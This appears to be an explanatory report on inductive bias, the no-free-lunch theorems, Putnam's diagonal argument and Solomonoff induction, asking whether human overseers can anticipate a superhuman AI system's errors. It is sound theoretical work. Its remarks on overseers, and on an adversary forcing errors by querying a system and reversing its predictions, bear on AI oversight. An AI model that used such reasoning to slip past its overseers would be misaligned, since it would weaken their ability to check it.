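# Must every learner have systematic biases, and can superhuman systems be trusted?

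## What does it mean for a learner to be biased?

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one conclusion to another when the data fit both. A learner here is any procedure, human or machine, that turns data into predictions, beliefs or actions, such as an experienced doctor, a spam filter or a large language model. "Prefer" means only that the learner returns one conclusion instead of the other. The term comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs from examples instead of hand-written rules, but the underlying difficulty is much older. Philosophers call it the problem of induction.

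AI systems now outperform the best people at a growing number of tasks, and someone still has to decide whether to act on their output. If every learner is biased and bias causes error, then these systems make errors too, perhaps where nobody is checking. How much of this argument holds depends heavily on what "biased" means.

### Why data never settle the next case

Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6 with 8, because the rule 2n, where n is the position in the sequence, gives 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) gives the same first three numbers, since one of the brackets is zero at each of those positions. At n = 4 the brackets multiply to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so the rule gives 8 + 6 = 14.

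These are only two of the possible rules. If we put a constant c in front of the brackets, the fourth number becomes 8 + 6c, so for any number we choose, some rule fits the data and predicts it. Observing that the fourth number is 8 would not settle the rule, because adding a term with a fourth bracket, (n − 4), changes the fifth number without changing the first four.

The longer rule looks contrived, so most people would bet against it, and they may well be right. But nothing in the three numbers justifies that bet. It comes from a distaste for contrived rules that people had before they saw the numbers.

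The same holds for any data set. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) note in *Bias in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit any given data perfectly, and that most of them are useless because they memorise the examples and do badly on everything else. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) traces this to the fact that deduction alone cannot establish any relationship between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not, so any inference from one to the other rests on an assumption about how they are related.

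### Mitchell's argument that learning needs bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell brought the word "bias" into machine learning in a 1980 paper, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from how well each fits the examples, as quoted in Dietterich and Kong's *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*. He claimed that a learner without such a bias cannot generalise at all.

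A learner without bias can label the examples it has seen but has no basis for labelling anything else. Suppose it must sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous by three yes-or-no features: a ring on the stem, spots on the cap and white gills. These features make eight kinds of mushroom, which can be labelled in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The learner starts with all 256 labellings and eliminates those that conflict with its examples. After it has seen six kinds, four labellings remain, one for each way of labelling the other two kinds. For either missing kind, two of the four labellings make it edible and two make it poisonous. After seven kinds, two labellings remain, and they differ on the eighth.

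*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* finds the same gap in what it describes as the common justification for a bias, that it has worked before. Success with one kind of problem does not entail success with the next, so a learner that relies on past success is already generalising. To do that, it needs what the paper calls a meta-inductive bias, which, on the paper's account, neither experience nor evolution can supply.

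### Restriction and preference

Inductive bias comes in two forms. A restriction bias excludes some hypotheses, while a preference bias ranks some hypotheses above others without excluding any. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) takes these terms from Mitchell's later textbook. Dietterich and Kong call them absolute and relative bias.

Linear regression is the standard example of restriction because it can fit only straight lines. Dietterich and Kong illustrate preference with programs that learn decision trees, which are branching sequences of simple questions about a case. These programs try small trees before large ones and stop if a small tree classifies the training examples correctly. Many learners have both kinds of bias.

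The difference between a preference and a restriction shows when new data contradict the simplest rule. Suppose the fourth number in the sequence is 14. A learner that prefers the simplest polynomial, but allows any, drops 2n, moves to the cubic rule and predicts 34 for the fifth number. A learner restricted to straight lines can't make that change. Its best line by least squares, 3.8n − 3, misses all four observations and predicts 16, and it will keep fitting a line to a curve however many more terms it receives. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on decision trees, calls preference bias the more desirable of the two, presumably because evidence can overturn it. But if a preference is strong enough, the learner may never collect that evidence, and the preference then works much like a restriction in practice.

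A learner can have a bias that nobody chose or even knows about. Many different settings of a neural network's weights can fit the training data perfectly and still make different predictions about new cases. The training procedure ends at one of these settings, and Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss its tendency to arrive at some settings rather than others as an implicit inductive bias.

Human vision has biases of this hidden sort too. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) describes shaded circles printed on a page, some of which look like bumps and others like hollows. The image on the retina is equally compatible with bumps, hollows and flat ink. The visual system interprets it by assuming that light comes from above, as sunlight does. Vision scientists had to discover this by experiment because introspection does not reveal it. The assumption works very well outdoors but produces an illusion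 on the page, where the circles are flat.

### Other things people call bias

In statistics, bias is a property of a learner's results. It is the gap between the learner's average answer, over repeated runs or samples, and the truth. In Dietterich and Kong's example, a learner fits straight lines to noisy points from a sine wave. Each new sample gives a slightly different line, but the average of all the lines still misses every bump in the wave. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average.

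In psychology, cognitive biases are systematic errors in human judgement. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied them as products of mental shortcuts such as availability, which is judging how probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. Gerd Gigerenzer replied that such shortcuts are often good tools, since they are fast, take little effort, and are frequently as accurate as slower reasoning. They disagree partly about which sense of "bias" to put first. Johnson says Gigerenzer focuses on what a bias does for a finite mind with too little evidence, while Kahneman and Tversky focus on where it departs from a standard of rationality.

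In news reports, "bias" usually means the unfair treatment of groups, for example by a program that screens loan applications. That subject has its own large literature, and this report does not discuss it further.

Philosophers disagree about whether these uses of "bias" share one underlying concept. Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), defines bias as systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, and accepts that the word has a neutral sense as well as a critical one. Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025) argues against positing the neutral sense. The machine-learning usage is compatible with either view, because "inductively biased" is a stipulated term that implies no criticism of the learner.

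### Systematic and random error

A systematic error recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case. Averaging over repeated attempts greatly reduces random errors, which scatter, but it does not remove systematic ones.

Kelly imagines an incompetent basketball referee who, when a defender slides into an attacker's path, blames either player, with no pattern. The reviewer of his book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews responds with a referee who always wrongly penalises the attacker in this situation, whichever team the attacker plays for. The reviewer thinks this referee is bad at his job but not biased. That may be right, but his errors are still systematic. A panel of referees like Kelly's could improve by comparing notes over many incidents, but comparing notes wouldn't help referees who always blame the attacker, because they would all make the same wrong call.

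Dietterich and Kong measured the two kinds of error in C4.5, a decision-tree learner. They gave it a simple task with two classes of points separated by a sloping line, and trained it 200 times on fresh samples of 200 examples. The average tree misclassified 536 of 22,801 test points. More than half of the trees were wrong at 297 of the points, so a majority vote among all 200 would still have misclassified those 297, which is 239 fewer than the average tree. The errors that remain after voting come from C4.5's inductive bias. It splits on one feature at a time, so its boundaries consist of vertical and horizontal pieces, and it had approximated the sloping line with vertical cuts.

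Whether an error counts as bias depends on what is repeated. Dietterich and Kong retrained their learner on new data each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead asked trained AI models the same question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each, and counted consistent wrong answers as bias and inconsistent ones as variance. A quirk that one model happened to pick up in training would look random across many retrainings, but it is systematic to somebody who has only that model.

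### Superhuman systems and their overseers

A superhuman system outperforms the best people on a stated measure. Such systems have existed for years in narrow fields. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale of AI progress by Morris and colleagues, whose top level is for systems that outperform 100% of humans. The scale lists the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold at that level.

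This is a much weaker condition than superintelligence. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reserve that term for a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts at virtually everything people care about. They explicitly exclude AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo. They also expect a system's abilities to be uneven, far above people's at some tasks and below them at others.

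A system's performance can also be uneven within a single task. "Outperforms" normally refers to a total or an average, such as games won or questions answered correctly. A program could beat the world champion in every match and still misjudge some position that the champion reads correctly. So knowing that a system is "superhuman" isn't enough to tell whether a person could catch it in a mistake.

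The overseer is the person, group or system that judges whether another system's output is acceptable. It may be a regulator, an engineer deciding whether to merge code that a program wrote, or another AI model that screens the output before anyone sees it. Overseers are also learners and have their own inductive biases.

### The argument in three steps

With these terms in place, the argument is short:

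1. Every learner has an inductive bias.
2. So every learner makes systematic errors.
3. So a superhuman system has errors that its overseers should expect.

Each part has current defenders. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) accept the opening claim for any mechanical procedure that maps data to conclusions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the argument to error. It uses the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern performance averaged over all possible problems, to argue that an algorithm that does well on some tasks must do poorly on the complementary ones. The conclusion about very capable systems appears in popular writing. In the newsletter essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye writes that superintelligence "just moves your blind spot."

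Neither of the two inferences marked "so" in the list is true by definition. Even the opening claim depends on what counts as the learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the claim about procedures whose only input is data. Many standard methods also take a model that the user chooses, so part of their bias comes from the user. Some preference might also be broad enough to do no lasting harm.

An inductive bias can favour the truth, so having one does not by itself imply systematic error. In the simple guessing model in *How to Shift Bias*, statistical bias is lowest when the inductive bias is correct and as strong as possible, and highest when it is equally strong but incorrect. Dietterich and Kong tested C4.5 on a problem whose true boundaries ran parallel to the axes, which its trees can represent exactly. The average tree made 17 errors, none of them systematic. Anyone who claims that every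 learner must err systematically therefore has to show that each learner's bias fails to fit some cases, and that the learner will actually meet some of them.

The last inference depends on what "expect" means. A publisher expects misprints in a long book without knowing which pages they are on. An overseer might likewise expect a superhuman system to make errors without knowing where, which is a reason for caution but doesn't help in judging a particular output. Expecting a particular error in a particular kind of case is far more useful, but it requires the overseer to know something about the system's bias, or about the cases, that the system has not already used. The fact that the system has a bias does not imply that someone less capable than the system can know this.

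## Do the no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner must fail somewhere?

The no-free-lunch theorems are the usual mathematical support for the claim that bias leads to error. Each theorem shows, for some class of learning problems, that no learner beats all others on every possible problem, or on average across all of them. The theorems prove that every learner fails in some logically possible world, but whether they imply anything about the actual world is disputed.

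### Three days of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction algorithm needs a guess before the first bowl, after T or N, and after TT, TN, NT or NN. With two possible guesses in each of these seven situations, there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms. An algorithm's error is the share of its three guesses that are wrong.

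The table compares two of the 128. "Repeat yesterday" predicts that today's bowl will be like yesterday's, and "do the opposite" predicts that it will differ. Both guess T on the first day.

| History | Wrong guesses by "repeat yesterday" | Wrong guesses by "do the opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
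| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Both columns contain the same numbers in a different order. Each algorithm has error 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one, as do the other 126 algorithms. For any algorithm, the days on which it is wrong determine the history. We know its first guess, so if we also know whether that guess was wrong, we know what the first bowl was like. We then know its second guess, and can work out the second bowl and then the third in the same way. Each of the eight patterns of right and wrong guesses therefore occurs in exactly one history. One pattern has no mistakes, three have one, three have two and one has three, which makes 12 wrong guesses out of 24. The average error is 1/2, no better than flipping a coin.

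Hedging doesn't help either. Suppose the algorithm states probabilities, and its error each day is the probability it gave to the wrong outcome. An algorithm that always says 50% has an error of 1/2 in every history, so it never does well or badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that more cautious forecasts make very high and very low errors rarer but don't change the average.

### Cases the learner has not seen

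The best-known no-free-lunch theorem concerns how well a learner classifies cases outside its training data. The mathematician David Wolpert proved it in the 1990s, and Schaffer published a version in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance". The theorem applies to any learner, any finite set of possible cases with two possible labels, and any training set that leaves some cases out. If we average over all possible labelings of the cases, with equal weight on each, the learner's expected error on the cases it has not seen is exactly 1/2.

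The mushroom example shows why. After the learner had seen six kinds, four labellings of the other two remained possible. Whatever the learner answers, it is right about both kinds under one labelling, right about one kind under two, and wrong about both under the fourth.

The theorem assumes that each answer is scored as simply right or wrong, and it can fail under other measures. If the error were the squared distance from a true number, for example, always guessing the middle of the range would beat always guessing the top, averaged over all problems. The theorem also excludes cases in the training set when measuring error, though most of learning theory includes them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this exclusion often makes little difference. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, it changes the measured error by less than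 about one in a million.

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) applied the result to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the held-back data. "Anti-cross-validation" follows the same steps but picks the candidate that makes the most mistakes. Averaged over all possible problems, the two procedures do equally well on unseen cases.

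### A version without the average

The theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) doesn't require giving all possible worlds equal weight, an assumption that is open to objection. It applies to any learner that sorts cases into two classes and sees fewer examples than half the number of possible cases. For every such learner, there is a problem that some rule solves without error, but on which the learner has an error rate of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The probability comes from the random choice of examples the learner sees.

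To prove this, we take 2m equally likely cases, where m is the number of examples the learner gets, and consider every way of labelling them. For any case the learner has not seen, we can pair up the labellings that differ only on that case. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training examples, so the learner gives the same answer under both and is wrong under exactly one. Its error on each unseen case therefore averages 1/2 over all labellings. At least half the cases are unseen, so its overall error averages at least 1/4. At least one labelling must then give it an expected error of 1/4 or more, and that labelling is the problem we needed to find.

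The figures 1/7 and 1/8 follow from the lower bound of 1/4 on the expected error. If the probability that the error reached 1/8 were less than 1/7, the expected error would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

This proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad one exists, so it doesn't require all labellings to be equally likely. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a computer-checked proof.

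The textbook also gives, as an exercise, a stronger bound than an error of 1/8. If the possible cases outnumber the examples by at least k to one, some solvable problem gives the learner an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). The bound is 45% at ten to one and 49.5% at a hundred to one. Possible photographs or paragraphs outnumber the examples in any training set by far more than that, so every learner that works with them does hardly better than guessing on some solvable problem.

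Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves similar results for learners that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones. In the simplest case, a method succeeds on a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Any method succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it fails on uncountably many. After the method's last mistake, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each sequence it succeeds on is therefore determined by a finite opening, and there are only countably many of those.

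Belot also quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had shown decades earlier how to defeat any learning machine. Putnam's method builds a sequence in which each entry is the opposite of what the machine predicts. A learner can fail in this way even when the world is very orderly. For "repeat yesterday", the method produces NTNTNT and so on, which "do the opposite" predicts perfectly after the first day.

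Putnam added that one can always build a second machine that learns everything the first can and also the sequence that defeated it. So on this measure of success, one learner can improve on another without a loss elsewhere, although no learner is the best.

### What structure does

Now suppose the kitchen cooks all the oatmeal in one batch, so that only TTT and NNN can occur. "Repeat yesterday" makes no mistakes in TTT and one in NNN, an average error of 1/6. "Do the opposite" makes two mistakes in TTT and three in NNN, an average of 5/6. No algorithm can beat 1/6 here, because any first guess is wrong in one of the two histories. NTN, where "repeat yesterday" is wrong every day, is still logically possible, but it never occurs in this kitchen.

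"Repeat yesterday" can beat a coin flip on average even if the kitchen isn't certain to cook in one batch. If it does so with probability q, and otherwise all eight histories are equally likely, the rule's expected error is q × 1/6 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2 − q/3, which is below the coin flip's 1/2 for any q above zero.

But a kitchen might alternate between a good recipe and a bad one, so that only TNT and NTN can occur. Then the two scores swap, and "do the opposite" has the error of 1/6. So we have to know at least roughly which structure the world has, not just that it has some, before we can say which algorithm will do well.

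Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes this point in general form. An algorithm's expected performance is the sum of its performance on each possible problem, weighted by the probability that the problem occurs. The performances depend only on the algorithm and the probabilities only on the world, so the sum is high only if the algorithm does well on the problems that are likely to occur.

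### The dispute over the average

Wolpert concluded from his theorems that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. He was making a claim about what justifies choosing one algorithm over another, and did not mean that they do equally well in practice. Almost every scientist prefers cross-validation to anti-cross-validation, and Wolpert thinks this preference rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has written down. In his 2020 chapter, he denies that the theorems are an argument for a uniform distribution over problems.

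Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the mathematics but dispute this reading of it. They argue that equal weighting is far from neutral, because it amounts to assuming that a separate coin flip decides the label of each unseen case, so that no number of examples could tell us anything about it. Since this assumption makes learning impossible, it is no surprise that all learners come out equally good. Wolpert holds that the user of an algorithm must show that it suits the actual world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the equal weights, and even the assumption that there is a probability distribution over possible worlds.

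Their other reply concerns methods that take a model from the user as well as data. In empirical risk minimisation, perhaps the most standard method in machine learning, the model is a set of candidate rules, and the method returns the one with the fewest mistakes on the training data. We can then ask how well the method does relative to the model the user chose.

When a learner picks the candidate with the fewest mistakes on n training examples from a finite number F of candidates, its expected error is at most √(ln F / (2n)) above that of the best candidate. With 10,000 examples, this gap is less than two percentage points for 1,000 candidates and less than three for a million. A learner that picks the candidate with the most training mistakes has an expected error within the same distance of the worst candidate's. Both results hold whatever the world is like, provided that the training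 examples and the later cases are independent draws from the same source.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's theorem, although the two seem to conflict. The guarantee is only that the result will be close to that of the best candidate, which may itself be poor. In a world where coin flips decide the labels, the best and worst candidates both have errors close to 1/2, so choosing well gains almost nothing.

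Wolpert also objects that guarantees of this kind hold the true rule fixed and average over the data sets that might have come up, whereas a real learner has one data set and doesn't know the true rule. This objection is part of an old dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians, which the theorems don't settle.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right to reject the claim that all learners are equivalent, since it depends on weighting all situations equally and Wolpert gives no good reason to do so. They still accept that any procedure that takes in only data will do badly in some situation where another procedure does well. This weaker claim needs no weights, and it covers the methods they defend, because a method together with a particular choice of candidates is such a procedure.

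Their defence also works less well for neural networks, as they acknowledge. A large network can represent almost any continuous function, so the set of candidates excludes very little, and much of the bias comes from the training procedure. A user then has no clearly stated assumption to examine.

### Hume's problem of induction

The dispute continues an argument that David Hume made in 1739–40. Hume wrote that even after we have constantly found two things together, "we have no reason to draw any inference" about things beyond our experience (quoted on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*). He argued that we cannot show by logic that the future will resemble the past, because we can suppose without contradiction that it won't. Nor, he thought, can we show it from experience, because an argument from past experience already assumes that the past is a guide.

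Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch theorems as a mathematical version of the part about logic. The part about experience has a counterpart too. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* describes an imaginary population in which each creature has a fixed answer to each of 19 possible inputs. There are 19 possible answers, and the correct one is always the input itself. Each day the creatures get one input, and those that answer wrongly die. After three days, all survivors answer those three inputs correctly. If the original population contained every possible set of answers in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gets a new input right on the fourth day, the same fraction as without selection. The survivors do better than chance only if the original population already contained a surplus of creatures with simple rules.

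Wolpert applies the same reasoning to track records. Suppose Professor Smith's methods have beaten Professor Jones's in most past comparisons. One rule predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones will now start to win. As many possible worlds favour the second rule as the first. Somebody who trusts an AI system because it has been right so far relies on the first rule, and the theorems don't support that rule without an assumption about the world.

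Some philosophers think Hume asked for too much. Elliott Sober argues that each inference from experience needs some assumption, but that it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". On this view, a doctor relies on particular facts about a disease, which we can question and test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this closer to how inquiry works, but admit it doesn't answer the sceptic, because every local assumption needs support from an earlier inference. They conclude that the theorems leave Hume's problem of induction roughly unchanged.

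The sceptical reading therefore applies too widely to help us decide whether to trust a system. If it is a reason to doubt a chess program, it is equally a reason to doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow and to doubt the overseer's own judgement, so it gives us no reason to distrust the program in particular.

### Do the theorems rule out general intelligence?

Several authors have used the theorems to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible or incoherent. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that no system could meet a definition of AGI that covers every computable task, because no single algorithm works best on every problem. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies which tasks occur and how often.

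Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, had already argued publicly that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem constrains any practical, finite system, but said that brains are still extremely general.

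The theorems do rule out universal intelligence, if that means doing at least as well as every other learner on every possible problem. They don't rule out a system that matches or exceeds people at everything people do, because those tasks are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible problems. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, argues that a general AI has to perform well in only one universe, ours, and can perform badly in the others. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* compares the theorem's setting to guessing the numbers on secret dice rolls, which has little in common with inventing a technology or carrying out a plan. It adds that the theorem is compatible with an AI that produces brilliant papers in every field every few minutes.

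The no-free-lunch theorems apply to human learning too, at least so far as it is a fixed procedure for drawing conclusions from data. If they ruled out general intelligence in the everyday sense, they would rule it out in people. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this and say that humans are not general either; we only feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Their position is consistent, but they define "general" so strictly that we can infer very little from its impossibility about what machines will be able to do. They themselves propose building systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do.

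Another argument is that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it. This argument doesn't depend on the no-free-lunch theorems, but it assumes that each task needs its own share of energy. If many tasks draw on the same skills, as accounting and engineering both use arithmetic, a generalist needs only one share of energy for those skills.

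### Must a superhuman system make errors in our world?

The theorems show that for every learner there is a possible world in which it fails, but they don't show that ours is such a world. So the other inference, that a superhuman system must make errors in our world, is invalid. In the kitchen that cooks one batch, for example, "repeat yesterday" is never wrong after the first day, even though the theorems apply to it as they do to every other algorithm.

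The claim that an algorithm's success on some tasks must be offset by failure on others has the same gap. Successes and failures do balance when all problems are weighted equally, but all the failures could be on problems that never arise.

The theorems also apply only when some cases are unseen. They do not cover a program that stores the right move for every position in noughts and crosses, because it has no unseen positions to generalise to.

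Belot proves that failures vastly outnumber successes, but this makes our world probably one of the failures only if we again weight all the possibilities equally. With equal weights, the chance that a learner gets 100 yes-or-no predictions in a row right is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Yet learners have runs like that all the time, for example when predicting whether the sun will rise. If we insisted that these were all flukes and that the next prediction is still a coin flip, we would have no reason to expect anything, including errors of a particular kind.

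Superhuman systems may still make errors in our world, because their biases may fit it badly in places. Whether they do is an empirical question. An opponent could also cause errors on purpose. Someone who can run a copy of a system can do what Putnam described and arrange for the opposite of whatever it predicts, at least where they control the outcome. This is a reason to expect errors, but it depends on there being a capable opponent in our world, which no theorem establishes.

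The proofs do not help much in finding errors either. The textbook proof shows that the learner fails on some labelling, but not which one. Putnam's method does produce a specific failure, but only by first obtaining the learner's predictions.

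## Could a universal learner escape bias?

By Belot's result, any method of prediction can succeed on only countably many endless sequences of zeros and ones. There are also only countably many computer programs, so the result doesn't rule out a learner that succeeds on every computable sequence, meaning every sequence a program can generate. Such a learner would still be biased towards computable patterns, but nobody could write down a rule that it would fail to learn. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner of this kind in 1964.

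### How Solomonoff induction works

The learner receives a sequence of zeros and ones, one entry at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next entry. It starts by considering every program that could be generating the data. Some of these programs print a fixed sequence, and others specify probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the next entry is a one.

Each program gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are the learner's prior. After each entry, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each program's weight by the probability that program gave the entry and then rescaling all the weights to add up to one. Its own prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

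*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares two short Python programs. The first prints zeros forever, and the second prints ten zeros and then ones forever. The second is longer because it has to count the zeros. Suppose the difference is 10 bits. The first program then starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the second, and seeing ten zeros leaves this ratio unchanged because both programs print them. If these were the only programs, the learner would give an eleventh zero a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If a one came instead, the first program's weight would fall to zero.

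### What the mixture costs

The usual measure of error here is log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. A predictor that gave it 50% loses 1 bit, one that gave it 25% loses 2 bits, and one that gave it 100% loses nothing.

On every sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any member i by at most −log₂ w(i), where w(i) is the member's starting weight. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof. A predictor's probability for a whole sequence is the product of its probabilities for the entries, so its total log loss is −log₂ of that product. The mixture's probability for the sequence is the sum of all the members' probabilities, each multiplied by the member's starting weight. No term in this sum is negative, so the mixture's probability is at least w(i) times member i's. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives the bound.

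With 1,024 equally weighted predictors, each has a weight of 1/1,024, and the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits more than the best predictor's, however long the sequence runs. If one predictor is always certain and always right, the mixture will give the actual next entry a probability of 50% or less at most ten times, since each such occasion adds at least one bit of loss. With Solomonoff's weights, the mixture's total loss is at most n bits more than that of any n-bit program.

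This bound holds for any data, unlike the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, which required independent draws from one source. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Rathmanner and Hutter, concludes that a mixture of all computable environments always contains an "expert" that does well, so the learner needs no assumptions about the particular problem.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

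No computer can run this mixture. The reason is Putnam's method of defeating a learning machine, which also works against predictors that state probabilities.

For any computable predictor p of binary sequences, there is a computable sequence whose pattern p never learns. A program can build this sequence one entry at a time by running p on the entries so far and choosing the next entry to which p gives the lower probability, or zero if there is a tie. The probabilities of zero and one add up to 1, so p gives the chosen entry a probability of at most 0.5 and loses at least one bit every time. Another predictor, with the program for the sequence built in, gets every entry right.

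As with "repeat yesterday", the sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Neth points out that a sequence of all zeros defeats a predictor that always predicts 50%. Another predictor picks whichever entry has been more common so far, and predicts 1 if there is a tie. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz notes in *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) that this rule is wrong every time on 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

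So every computable learner fails on some computable pattern. The mixture of all computable predictors therefore cannot be computable. If it were, Putnam's method would produce a computable sequence on which the mixture lost at least one bit per entry, so its total loss would grow without limit. This contradicts the fact that some member of the mixture would predict that sequence perfectly, which would keep the mixture's total loss from exceeding −log₂ of that member's weight.

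Solomonoff also proposed a version including programs that may eventually stop printing permanently. A computer can approximate the weights in this version more and more closely, but Sterkenburg shows that this doesn't solve the problem. Getting a prediction requires stopping the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

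Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that complex learners can learn more patterns than simple ones, but no learner can learn them all, even with unlimited data and computing time. For any predictor, a program can generate a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor and reversing its answers. This program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore have roughly n bits or more itself.

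### What an observer needs to build the sequence

Building the sequence requires control of the outcome and a way to run or query p, but no understanding of p. If you can see a machine's prediction of which hand you will raise, you can raise the other one, no matter how much smarter than you the machine is. This doesn't work if the prediction is hidden until you have raised your hand.

An observer who can't see the learner's answers is much worse off. In *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, Leshem (2026) constructs a single computable predictor whose average error shrinks to zero on every sequence that a primitive recursive program can generate. Primitive recursive programs are roughly those where every loop has a limit on its repetitions before it starts. This class is very large and includes programs that would take astronomically long to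 run.

Putnam's argument shows that Leshem's predictor still fails on some other computable sequence, but no primitive recursive program can generate that sequence. An observer who is limited to these programs and cannot query the predictor therefore can't write one that keeps making it predict wrongly. If the observer can query the predictor, they can do this by reversing its answers.

Anyone can make a predictor wrong about half the time by having it predict coin flips. But no other predictor would do better, and an observer can't tell which guesses will be wrong. So although Putnam's argument guarantees that a stronger learner has systematic failures somewhere, it doesn't give a weaker observer any way to foresee them from outside.

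### The choice of programming language

No computer can run Solomonoff's mixture, and even as an ideal for real learners to approximate, it is biased, because its weights depend on the language in which the programs are written. Neth describes a "gruesome" language whose basic operations make the program for "ten zeros, then ones" shorter than the program for "all zeros". A learner that uses this language expects a one after ten zeros.

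The standard reply is that the choice of language matters only up to a constant. A universal programming language can run programs from any other by using a translator of some fixed length, c bits. The shortest program for a sequence is then at most c bits longer in one language than in the other, and the starting weights differ by a factor of at most about 2^c. This factor stays the same as the data accumulate, so enough data will outweigh it. Neth accepts that any two of Solomonoff's priors almost surely converge on the same predictions in the long run.

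But the constant can be very large. With a translator of 1,000 bits, the weights can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. And no finite amount of data is enough for every language. After a million zeros, a learner will still predict a one if its language has "a million zeros, then ones" as a basic instruction. Rejecting that language as contrived relies on the same distaste for contrived rules that made us continue 2, 4, 6 with 8, and Solomonoff's theory was supposed to justify that distaste.

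Neth argues that the two defences of the ideal also conflict. One appeals to convergence to address the worry about language, and the other appeals to approximation to address the worry about computability, but computable approximations need not converge. By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and different approximations can rule out different sequences. Two learners using different approximations could therefore see the same data forever and move towards complete disagreement. The convergence results also concern learners that only observe, whereas an agent that chooses its own actions may never explore enough to correct its errors.

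### Is a preference for simplicity universal?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, use Solomonoff's prior to answer the no-free-lunch theorems. Like Sterkenburg and Grünwald, they reject weighting all problems equally. They would give more weight to problems that a short program can describe. They call this bias universal because it favours structured problems in general, rather than one particular kind of structure. The bias works against patternless problems, but no learner can predict those anyway, just as none can predict coin flips.

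They first prove that if problems occur with the probabilities in Solomonoff's prior, some algorithm has an expected error below 1/2 on unseen cases. Learners therefore don't all perform equally well on average under this prior, but the advantage may be tiny, and they call the result "extremely weak".

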